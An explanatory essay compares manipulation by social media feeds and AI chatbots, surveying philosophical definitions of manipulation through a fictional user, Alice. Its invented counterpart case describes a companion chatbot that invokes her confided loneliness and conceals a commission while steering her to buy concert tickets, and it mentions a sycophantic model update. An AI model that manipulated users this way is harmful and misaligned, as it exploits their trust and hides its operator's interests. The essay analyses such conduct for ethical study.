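# Manipulation by AI systems and by media platforms, and whether the two differ in kind

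## How feeds and chatbots influence their users

A social media feed is the stream of posts, videos and advertisements that a platform such as Facebook, X or LinkedIn shows each user. A chatbot is a program that answers a user's messages with text, speech or images that an AI model generates. Both affect what people believe, feel and do. A feed does this by selecting and ordering existing material (curation), while a chatbot does it by writing to the person. Both can use data about a user to tailor what they show or write (personalisation), and the user may not notice.

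Philosophers and regulators have argued for years over whether feeds manipulate their users. Chatbots are now accused of manipulation too, and it is unclear whether manipulation by a system that writes differs in kind from manipulation by a feed. The answer depends partly on how the two systems work.

### How a feed works

A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so its software first collects candidates and then chooses among them. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, Facebook's software gathers all posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaves out those flagged for breaking the platform's rules, and uses a small, fast model to cut the rest to about 500. The "For You" feed on X also takes in posts from strangers. It finds these by comparing a numerical summary of the user's past activity with similar summaries of posts,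 according to the documentation released with the feed's code (X, 2026).

A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or stop to look at each remaining post. It bases these estimates mainly on past behaviour. Meta's list of inputs includes how many seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often she scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past seven. In simple terms, the model uses how similar people reacted to similar posts, as Narayanan explains in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches short videos for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million of them.

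The software next turns the estimates into a single score. X gives the general form, which in slightly fuller notation reads:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post and a is one of the possible actions. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that the user takes that action on the post, and wₐ is the action's weight. On X, likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. As an invented example, suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 10 and a block −20. A friend's party photo with predicted probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.1%, respectively, scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.28. A news article with 15%, 0.5% and 0.1% scores 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.18. The photo ranks higher in the feed, although the user is more likely to like the article.

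The weights therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders often do not know them. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a notice from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that the January 2026 release of X's code did not appear to include the weights.

After ranking the posts, the platform makes adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. The user's reactions as she scrolls then become training data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes this loop at a platform with 1.2 billion members. The model learns from up to 1,000 of the most recent posts that each member saw and what the member did about each one, and LinkedIn updates it daily with new interactions. Members contribute data even when they don't click, because one of the actions the model predicts is a "long dwell",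 which means staying on a post for longer than a set time. LinkedIn's main measures of the feed's success are time spent on it and the number of likes, comments and reshares. In tests on live traffic, the new model raised the first by 2.10% and the second by 3.52% compared with its predecessor.

The industry uses the term "engagement" for user activity such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. Platforms have broader aims, such as advertising revenue and users who come back for years, but nobody can measure how much one post at one moment contributes to them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this is why platforms use engagement instead, since every post yields an immediate signal. The choice of signal affects what people see. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often users clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. It then switched to ranking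 by expected viewing time.

These models have limited ability to predict what any one person will engage with. The same essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1% on most platforms in 2023, and at a little over 5% on TikTok. The models are better at identifying posts that will be popular with many people or with a particular small group. Platforms also use signals other than engagement. Meta asks users in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts the answers for other posts, and Facebook offers buttons for seeing more or less of something.

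Still, the standard design infers a user's preferences from her behavior rather than from what she would say she wants. *Shape Your Feed*, a paper by Xu, Qi and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports that users often find a persistent mismatch between their stated interests and what such systems deliver. In the system it proposes, users can type or speak requests, such as for less clickbait, and a language model rescores the candidate posts accordingly. The final ranking combines that score with the usual engagement prediction. Even in this system, the language model mostly reorders other people's posts, though it also writes short explanations of why a post appears.

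### How a chatbot works

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or hold a conversation, so developers train it further. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

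The scores are based on human judgement. In one common method, raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions to score millions of responses that no person has looked at. Users can act as raters too. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its 2025 account of an update that had made a model too flattering, that it also uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's responses. Like a click on a feed, a thumbs-up records how a person reacted in the moment and can shape what the system produces later.

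The company that offers a chatbot, its operator, is not always the company that trained the model. Operators steer the model with instructions, usually called a system prompt, that the software places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. The system prompt can give the model a name and personality, rule out certain topics, or require the model to recommend the operator's own products.

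A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Products with a memory save notes or transcripts and add the relevant parts to the model's input. When a user writes "long day again", the response depends on the model's training, the operator's instructions, the saved notes and the conversation so far. Training gives the model a general manner that suits many people, which the notes then adapt to that user.

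Companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant, rely heavily on both additions. The instructions supply a character, and the memory supplies a shared past. These chatbots can also use what people tell them about how they feel and why, which a feed mostly has to infer. If a user objects that she is too tired to go out, the chatbot's next message can address that objection, while a feed can only change which posts come next.

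### Ways of influencing a person

Influence, in the broad sense, means any non-accidental effect on what a person believes, feels, wants or does. The term does not imply wrongdoing. For example, a café influences its guests when it plays slow music so that they stay longer.

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons and evidence to weigh. A doctor persuades her patient this way when she lays out the success rates of two treatments and then recommends one.

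Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a car dealer winds back the mileage counter before a sale. Coercion uses a threat that leaves the other person no acceptable alternative. For example, a landlord might tell a tenant to withdraw a complaint or lose the flat.

Nudging changes how options appear without removing any of them or making any much more expensive or much harder to choose. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf.

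Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. For example, a relative might sigh about how few years she has left whenever someone cancels a visit. She may be telling the truth, and she threatens nobody. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, including how much deception counts as manipulation and whether some nudges do. A single conversation can contain several of these kinds of influence, which is one reason a verdict on a feed or chatbot as a whole tends to be too coarse.

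### Alice and the concert

Two cases illustrate the comparison. The first is slightly shortened from *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), by the philosopher Joris Graff. One evening, a woman called Alice opens Sharely, a fictional social network. She scrolls past photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs, and grows dissatisfied with her own life, since she has lately spent all her free evenings at home. Then she sees an advertisement for a ticket seller and follows the link. She finds a concert the next weekend by a band she knows a little and vaguely likes, asks her friend Brandon to come along, and buys two tickets.

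Sharely's ranking model set the order of the posts. The model is rewarded for the time users spend on the site and the advertisements they click, because those bring in money for Sharely's parent company, Telos. It has learned from many users' data that people with profiles like Alice's tend to click on advertisements for late-night events after they have seen friends at similar events, especially in the evening, and no employee had to think of this pattern. Graff doubts that such a system has the intentions that manipulation usually requires, and uses the case to argue that the wrong lies in the risk to Alice's autonomy.

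Graff concedes that Sharely is simpler than real platforms, where separate systems usually handle posts and advertisements and people set some of the rules by hand. Meta likewise says that the system that ranks friends' posts on Facebook does not select the advertisements between them. On a real platform, an evening like Alice's might therefore happen only if several systems interacted, or by chance. The case illustrates what curation could do but is not evidence of how often it happens.

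The second case is invented as a counterpart to Graff's. In this one, Alice talks to a companion chatbot most evenings and has no feed. Over several weeks she has told the chatbot that she stays in, that her friends seem to go out without her, and that the evenings feel long. The product has saved notes on all this. One evening the chatbot writes that it has been thinking about how lonely her evenings have sounded, and asks whether this one is any better. After a few messages about it, the chatbot mentions a concert the next weekend by a band she once said she liked, and suggests she invite Brandon. She buys two tickets.

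The company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the sale, much as Telos earns money from the click, and Alice does not learn this from the conversation. The operator allows the chatbot to suggest events that pay a commission but did not instruct it to bring up her loneliness first. It does so because similar responses scored well in training.

The person, mood, purchase and commercial interest are therefore roughly the same in both cases, but how Alice is led to the purchase differs. Neither case involves coercion, and what she is shown or told is mostly true. The friends did go to the parties, her evenings have been lonely, and the band is playing. Only the chatbot's claim to have "been thinking" about her is doubtful. The concert may even do her good. If something is wrong in either case, a lie about the concert or a bad evening out cannot fully explain it.

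### Four criteria and a working definition

Four features recur when people try to say what makes influence manipulative, and each can be tried on both versions of Alice.

Concealment concerns whether Alice is aware of the influence, or could easily become aware of it. She can see every photo on Sharely and every word in the chat, but not the reason for the photos' order or the chatbot's instructions. Intent concerns whether anyone aimed to influence her this way, and in both cases the nearest human decision is a general one about revenue or scores. Effect concerns whether the influence changed what she did, since she might have gone to the concert anyway, and whether the change left her worse off. Consent concerns what she agreed to. She accepted terms of service both times and chose to tell the chatbot about her evenings, but presumably not to help it sell tickets.

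On one workable definition, two forms of influence differ in kind when they need different moral explanations or different remedies, not merely more of the same. By that definition, a chatbot that changed twice as many minds as a feed would be a bigger problem of the same kind. Facebook already lets users switch to an unranked feed, which lists posts in reverse chronological order. If such a feed would fix what is wrong on Sharely, chatbots would need a different remedy, because they have no unranked version to switch to, and this would count towards a difference in kind.

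This is a working definition, and others are possible. A psychologist might ask instead whether the two systems act on different mental processes, and an engineer might ask whether they run on different machinery. The moral and practical definition is useful because its answer bears on what people should do. However, it also counts two wrongs as different in kind when they have the same moral explanation but need different remedies for purely technical reasons. A difference in remedy alone is therefore weaker than a difference in moral explanation.

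## The main definitions of manipulation

Influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion and still not be manipulation. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview, for example, is trying to influence the panel without arguing with them or threatening them, and nobody minds. Philosophers have tried for decades to say what else makes influence manipulative.

They have also asked what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. This question is separate from how to define manipulation, because someone could agree that the chatbot manipulated Alice and still think it did her no wrong, or think that Sharely wronged her without manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and last revised in March 2026, covers many of the rival answers to both questions. Noggle is a party to the dispute, since two of the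 best-known definitions are his own.

Most definitions require the manipulator to intend something. It is doubtful that a ranking model or a chatbot intends anything, so read strictly, these definitions may not apply to Alice's case. Comparing them requires assuming for now that something else, such as the company's aim of selling tickets, can stand in for an intention.

### Getting around reason, or corrupting it

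Since manipulation differs from rational persuasion, one natural way to define it is as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. The standard example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message to drink Coke flashes by too fast to notice and the viewer then buys one. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this, but most people would call it manipulation if it could.

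But hardly anything else would qualify. The target of a guilt trip may think about it all week before she gives in. Alice also deliberated in both cases when she chose a band she vaguely liked and decided whom to invite.

A looser definition requires only that the target not notice the influence, which makes manipulation a kind of hidden influence. Joseph Raz loosened the definition differently, writing that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, this definition is far too broad. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body may tell smokers nothing new, but they still don't seem manipulative. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him and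 not expecting her to reflect on his choice of cologne.

In more recent definitions, the target can still reason while being manipulated. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it need not bypass anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo wrote in 2025 that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator needs her reasoning, because his plan depends on what she will conclude.

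Suppose Alice ought to get out more, and the concert would do her good. She may still go for the wrong reason. On Sharely she acts on envy, and in the chat she acts on what looks like a friend's advice but may be influenced by a commission. Both cases plausibly count as manipulation. Yet a defender of either company could say that loneliness is an excellent reason to go to a concert with a friend, and that the system merely reminded her of it. Whether that is right depends on which reasons matter: the ones Alice would give, the ones a well-informed adviser would give, or moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of this kind are hard to assess until someone specifies which reasons they mean.

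### Trickery

A liar tries to give someone a false belief. Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation extends this idea to other states of mind. In his metaphor, people have psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should make whatever matters most stand out. These ideals also cover attention, so a person who dwells on a minor point falls short of them even if everything she believes is true. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings.

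Shakespeare's Iago is the usual example of a manipulator. He gives Othello false beliefs, but also unfounded suspicions and jealousy out of proportion to the evidence.

Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* uses pairs of examples to show that the definition handles some everyday cases well. A seller who bakes cookies before showing a house manipulates the buyers, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A bakery that puts warm cookies in an open window does not manipulate anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie. A father who wants his daughter to save her money manipulates her if he makes her feel guilty about the worry her trip to Brazil will cause, but not if he makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer. The technique is the same within each pair, and only the fit between the feeling and the situation differs. Noggle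 therefore does not object to emotional appeals as such. He uses the term "non-rational counselling" for appeals such as describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight.

Other definitions of this kind are narrower. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that the house seller offers no reasons at all. She also thinks Noggle's definition is too broad. In one of her cases, an adviser tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election, and the president agrees to invade. The president is now more selfish than he ought to be, but the adviser seems to have informed him rather than manipulated him. Barnhill therefore adds that the lapse must be of a kind that typically goes against the target's interests, or is likely to do so in the circumstances.

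The hardest cases for all these versions involve no faulty state. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. She need not believe anything false, and her alarm may be fitting. Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The voters are right to accept her arguments. If she manipulates them, manipulation does not require trickery, and Renzo's account has a problem too. One might reply that she does not manipulate them and is only a hypocrite who argues well.

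Sharely fits the trickery definition fairly well. Every photo is real, but Alice's friends post their best evenings and not their quiet nights at home, and a long run of these photos keeps her attention on the best ones. She is plausibly more dissatisfied than the facts warrant. In the chat, the faulty state is more likely to be Alice's belief that the suggestion comes from something that has been thinking about her and has nothing to sell. Without that belief, the chatbot is more like Klenk's politician, since a concert with a friend is a sensible answer to lonely evenings.

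### Whose standards?

People disagree about which facts are relevant to a decision and which emotions suit it, so a definition of manipulation in terms of ideals needs to say whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reconstructs Noggle's 1996 argument for using the influencer's standards. An objective standard for emotions may not exist, and an influencer who didn't know the target's own standards could never tell whether he was manipulating her. Noggle drew an analogy with lying, where a speaker who says something he thinks is false is lying even if it turns out to be true.

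Judging influence by the influencer's own ideals has an odd consequence, which Noggle accepted. A racist who stirs up racial fears that he sincerely thinks justified does not manipulate anyone. Werner presses the point with a school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her, because he believes she ought to feel afraid. Another hypothetical character, Egon, thinks other people's minds are in ideal condition whenever they serve him. He can flatter, deceive and intimidate people without manipulating them, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal. An objective standard, which Jason Hanna and others prefer, avoids these results. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the matter.

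Whether a ranking model manipulates depends on how this dispute is resolved. If the influencer's standards decide what counts as manipulation, Sharely's model does not manipulate Alice. It predicts clicks and viewing time and, as far as anyone can tell, has no view about how envious she ought to be, so it cannot lead her away from what it thinks best. Treating the model's reward as its standard gives the same result, because the model would then be like Egon, and its ideal Alice would be one who clicks.

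Nobody at Telos thought of the pattern, so nobody there was trying to make Alice envious. This is a problem for using their standards instead, even though some of them would probably agree that envy is a poor reason to buy a concert ticket.

The chatbot is a less clear case. Unlike a ranking model, a language model can write a sensible paragraph about good and bad reasons for going to a concert. Whether this amounts to having a standard is debatable, since the same model might write something quite different under other instructions.

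An objective standard removes this difficulty, because a machine with no standards of its own can still produce a faulty state in Alice. But somebody then has to decide which of her feelings are appropriate. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe various sales practices as manipulative. She accused them of seeing manipulation wherever people, often poorer people, made choices that the two economists thought irrational. A critic who dislikes late-night concerts could make the same mistake about Alice.

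### Pressure, and either/or definitions

Mark's threat over lunch suggests another family of definitions, in which manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused with no consequence worse than awkwardness.

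A definition based only on pressure would leave out pure misdirection, in which the target feels no pressure at all. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure accept that manipulation has other forms and claim only that this sort of pressure is sufficient for manipulation. Even that narrower claim is doubtful. Barnhill describes two shoppers who grab the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other lets go, although she does not expect violence. The first shopper has intimidated her, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word for it.

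Alice is under little pressure in either case. Sharely does not penalize her for closing the app, and the chatbot mentions the concert only once. But the chatbot could add pressure in a way that Sharely could not. If Alice declined and the chatbot replied that it would be sad to think of her at home again, she would have a motive much like the patient's.

Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed an early version of this view in 1978. In his final definition, a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness. He included weakness to cover cases like that of Jones, who is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie. Jones accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she admits it at once. She hides nothing from him and makes no threat.

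The mention of deception makes the definition too broad, as Todd shows with a variation on another of Rudinow's cases. A man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that ends up there. He dupes them but does not seem to manipulate them. Rudinow argued that this is because the man exploits a goal the drivers already have, whereas a manipulator would change it. In Todd's version, the man says that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, and the drivers decide to go to Minsk. Their goal has changed, but they still seem merely duped.

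Todd suspects that the missing element is special knowledge of the target, since the man relies only on the general fact that people trust what strangers tell them. Writing in 2013, Todd adds that this may also explain why advertising, which typically aims at groups and relies on general facts about psychology, usually falls short of manipulation. If he is right about the role of special knowledge, personalisation weakens this excuse for advertising on both kinds of system. Sharely uses Alice's profile, her friends and the time of day. The chatbot uses what she has confided about her evenings, which is more intimate and includes her own explanation of how she feels.

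Rudinow's formula probably covers both cases, if susceptibility to envy or loneliness is a weakness. The chatbot may also meet the deception condition. But the formula does not explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses should both count as manipulation.

### Mistakes and clusters

Noggle tries to supply the missing explanation in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a teenager might nag for a new phone until his mother buys one, although she still thinks he should not have it.

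Pressure may not always work like this. Another of Klenk's examples is Taylor, who hates drinking but lives in a fraternity with a heavy drinking culture because he needs a cheap room in an expensive city. He drinks to keep his place. Taylor may have decided that the room is worth it, in which case he acts on his better judgement and makes no obvious mistake. The pressure on him still seems manipulative to many people, including Klenk.

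The mistake account can apply to Alice even if going to the concert is a good idea, because a faulty state of mind while she is deciding is enough. Both cases probably count as manipulation under this account, since the Sharely case involves excessive envy and the chat case involves misplaced trust.

Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition of this type will succeed. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that a set of criteria governs the use of the word but none of them is necessary. Felicia Ackerman suggested something similar in 1995. Barnhill confesses that the idea tempts her, and jokes that she will adopt it when her readers raise seventeen counterexamples to her own definition. Cohen's central metaphor is that of operating a person like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on several features:

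- an intention to influence the person in this mechanical way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the target
- departure from what people would expect in the situation

No single counterexample can refute such a view, but it also draws no sharp line in borderline cases. It makes the concept of manipulation very broad, too. Cohen, for example, counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly.

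By Cohen's list, the chatbot is closer than the feed to the clear cases of manipulation. Both systems exploit a vulnerability, and neither shows Alice why she sees what she does. But the chatbot responds to her particular thoughts, and a hidden commission from a confidant would surprise her even more than well-timed advertising from a social network. Cohen's account has no sharp boundaries, so this difference can only be one of degree.

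Noggle and Cohen comment on each other's accounts in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, so the disagreement is ongoing. It may not need resolving for some purposes. Barnhill has argued elsewhere that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether it is a problem.

### Why manipulation is wrong

If calming a nervous guest is manipulation, then manipulation can hardly be wrong in itself. Cohen accepts this in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, arguing that no feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case, and that people need manipulation as a "social lubricant". Most philosophers define the term more narrowly and see at least a presumption against manipulation, though few think it is always wrong on balance. For example,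 an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems justified. There are several proposals for what grounds the presumption.

Harm is the obvious explanation of what makes manipulation wrong, since manipulators often leave people poorer or trap them in bad relationships. But suppose a woman is wavering in her decision to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to it. She benefits, yet it would have been better if the friend had found another way. One reply is that harm makes manipulation worse but isn't the only thing wrong with it. Another is to take a wider view of what counts as a loss. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, bases one of his two objections on welfare, arguing that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. That objection applies to Alice even if she enjoys the concert and so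 isn't harmed in the narrow sense.

Others say that manipulation undermines autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and even counts on her making one. She adds that an autonomous person might not even want a life without manipulation, given how much of it there is in romance. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false beliefs and pressure leave a person less able to reach the goals she has set herself, which reduces her autonomy even if she still chooses. Graff's verdict on Sharely is also based on autonomy, and it doesn't require a manipulator with intentions.

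A third proposal comes from Kant's idea that one must not treat people as mere things. Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Renzo adds that the manipulator makes the target's agency serve the manipulator's ends. The friend of the wavering woman seems to be an exception, because the end is the woman's own. Renzo replies that the friend still imposes an end on her, that she achieve her goal, when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Mills's description fits a ranking model very well, since the model selects posts by the reactions it predicts. A chatbot does produce reasons, some of them good, but its training favoured responses that scored well, and both sound reasons and flattery can score well.

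Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not a distinct kind of wrong, and that manipulating someone wrongs them only by violating some independent right of theirs. It is hard to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and to give a reason for believing in it besides saving the theory. A defender could go through the cases one by one and, where no such right can be found, say that the behaviour is unpleasant but wrongs nobody.

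Gibert's view would also change the comparison between feeds and chatbots. Alice might complain that the chatbot, a supposed confidant, hid a commission from her, and that Sharely used her data to choose when to show her an advertisement. If those complaints rest on different rights, the two cases need different moral explanations, whether or not both are manipulation. Patricia Greenspan's account has a similar implication, because she holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and people accept different terms from a friend than from a noticeboard.

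### Manipulating people and manipulating situations

One distinction in this literature seems especially well suited to feeds and chatbots. The sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman drew a version of it in 1973, when they separated "environmental" from "psychic" manipulation. Another of Rudinow's cases illustrates it. A man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. When it refuses, he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down and, convinced that he is a suicide risk, bring him back. The admitting officer is not fooled but has to admit him.

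Smith gets his way with the police by changing what they believe, and with the psychiatrist by changing her circumstances. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation. The political scientist William Riker devoted a book to the situational kind, which he called heresthetic and described as "structuring the world so you can win". A legislator might defeat a bill by adding an amendment so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote against it. Gerrymandering, or redrawing electoral districts to favour one party, does not require anyone to change their mind.

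A chatbot addresses Alice, while a feed arranges what is around her, but a feed can still manipulate her and not only her situation. Sharely did not alter Alice's options, since the concert would have taken place anyway and she remained free to stay at home. Its influence was psychological because, by putting things in a certain order, it changed how she felt about staying at home. Iago similarly influences Othello's mind by leaving a handkerchief where it will arouse his suspicion.

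Chatbots can also change situations. Barnhill describes a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. During the discussion, one parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other parent now has a good reason to give in, because refusing would disappoint the children. A chatbot with access to Alice's messages could do something similar by inviting Brandon to the concert before mentioning it to her.

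Barnhill instead distinguishes manipulating a person from manipulating a situation. Manipulating a person means making her respond in a way that falls short of the ideal, whether by talking to her or by changing her surroundings. Manipulating a situation means changing it so that the response the manipulator wants becomes the ideal one. If Sharely and the chatbot manipulate at all, they both manipulate Alice herself, so the distinction gives no reason to think that the two technologies differ in kind.

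For the two cases as they stand, the choice of definition makes more difference than the choice of technology, if a company's aims may again stand in for an intention:

| Manipulation is … | Alice and her feed | Alice and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| influence that bypasses deliberation | No | No |
| interference with someone's response to reasons | Probably | Probably |
| trickery, by the influencer's standards | No, if the model has none | Unclear |
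| trickery, by an objective standard | Probably, through excessive envy | Probably, through misplaced trust |
| pressure short of coercion | No | No, unless it answers a refusal with disappointment |
| deception or playing on a weakness | Probably, through weakness | Probably, through both |
| inducing a mistake | Probably | Probably |
| a cluster of features | To some degree | To a greater degree |

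## Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Alice does not know why Sharely showed her party photos just before the advertisement, or that the chatbot's operator earns a commission on her tickets. Many people would say that her ignorance makes both cases manipulative, and that the same influence would be unobjectionable if she knew about it. One well-known definition of manipulation requires the influence to be hidden.

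### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They explain "hidden" in a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). The target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The manipulator must also intend to hide it. Manipulators usually influence the target by exploiting one of her weaknesses, but hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition.

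The argument starts from persuasion and coercion, which people normally recognise. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that customers stay out longer on summer evenings, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. Staff who give in to the threat had no acceptable alternative, but they understand why they stayed. Now suppose the manager makes the same threat but has no power to fire anyone. The staff still know that she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how, and Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation. In their view, manipulation deprives people of authorship over their decisions, which is why someone who discovers it feels "played".

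Two cases about martinis support the point. In the first, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends openly put the finest ones in front of you until you have one. They tempted you into a bad decision, but you knew what they were doing and could resist. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles, unaware that your friends planned this, and decide not to drink. This decision is better by your own standards, yet Susser and colleagues think that only the second group of friends manipulated you. Someone who knows about an attempt to influence her can weigh it like any other consideration and discount it if she likes.

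Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what an influencer would have to reveal. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people act on reliable assumptions about why things are as they are. The average smoker can guess that health officials want to discourage her from smoking and that the picture is meant to disgust her. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, the influence would have been hidden even though the picture was visible.

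It is often impossible to find out whether a hidden influence changed a particular decision. Susser and colleagues therefore also assess "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. One of their examples comes from a leaked 2017 Facebook document, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt insecure. Susser and colleagues judge this practice manipulative beyond doubt, but Facebook denied having engaged in it. They also consider it manipulative that Uber showed drivers maps that blurred the difference between current and predicted demand. They don't say the same of Uber's practice of lining up the next ride before the current one had ended, because drivers could see what was going on, even if they may have felt pressured.

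The chatbot fits this definition better than Sharely does. Its operator knows about the commission and has chosen not to mention it where Alice would see it. Nobody at Telos knows that party photos on Sharely make people like Alice click on concert advertisements, so the company can hardly intend to hide it.

### Open manipulation and innocent hiding

However, manipulation may not have to be hidden. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that some manipulation is open, and uses Barnhill's example of a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she cancels. Mike doesn't hide what he wants or how he hopes to get it.

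Klenk adds two online cases. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but begins to have doubts anyway. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up anger, and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still leaves the site more resentful. If these two are victims of manipulation, teaching users how feeds work will not be enough to protect them.

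Susser and colleagues would say that Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist the guilt, and that she simply acted on a bad reason if she could have resisted it. But this ignores that Mike supplied the bad reason on purpose and kept pressing it because he expected it to work, which many people would call manipulation. Their answer works only if we already accept that manipulation must be hidden.

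Klenk also argues against the hidden-influence view without relying on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman tries to play on a buyer's pride, but the buyer sees through it. On the hidden-influence view, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer. Whether he manipulates someone then depends on the buyer's alertness, or on luck, when it should depend on the salesman. Klenk fears that this view also shifts responsibility to victims and encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

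These objections are weaker than the guilt-trip example. A failed attempt to deceive someone isn't deception either, but it can still be wrong, and Susser and colleagues can say the same about the salesman. A victim who could have noticed the influence isn't to blame for that reason, just as someone who left a window open isn't to blame for a burglary. Klenk points out that proponents could also define manipulation as attempted hidden influence, which would make the customer's alertness irrelevant. But that definition still wouldn't cover Mike, because he never tried to hide anything.

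Hidden influence can also be innocent. A nurse who assists in an operation affects the patient in ways the patient never notices, and nobody would call her manipulative. Klenk mentions this case only in passing, because his opponents mainly claim that manipulation must be hidden, not that all hidden influence is manipulation. Susser and colleagues can still explain why the nurse isn't manipulative, because she isn't trying to hide and does roughly what patients assume nurses do.

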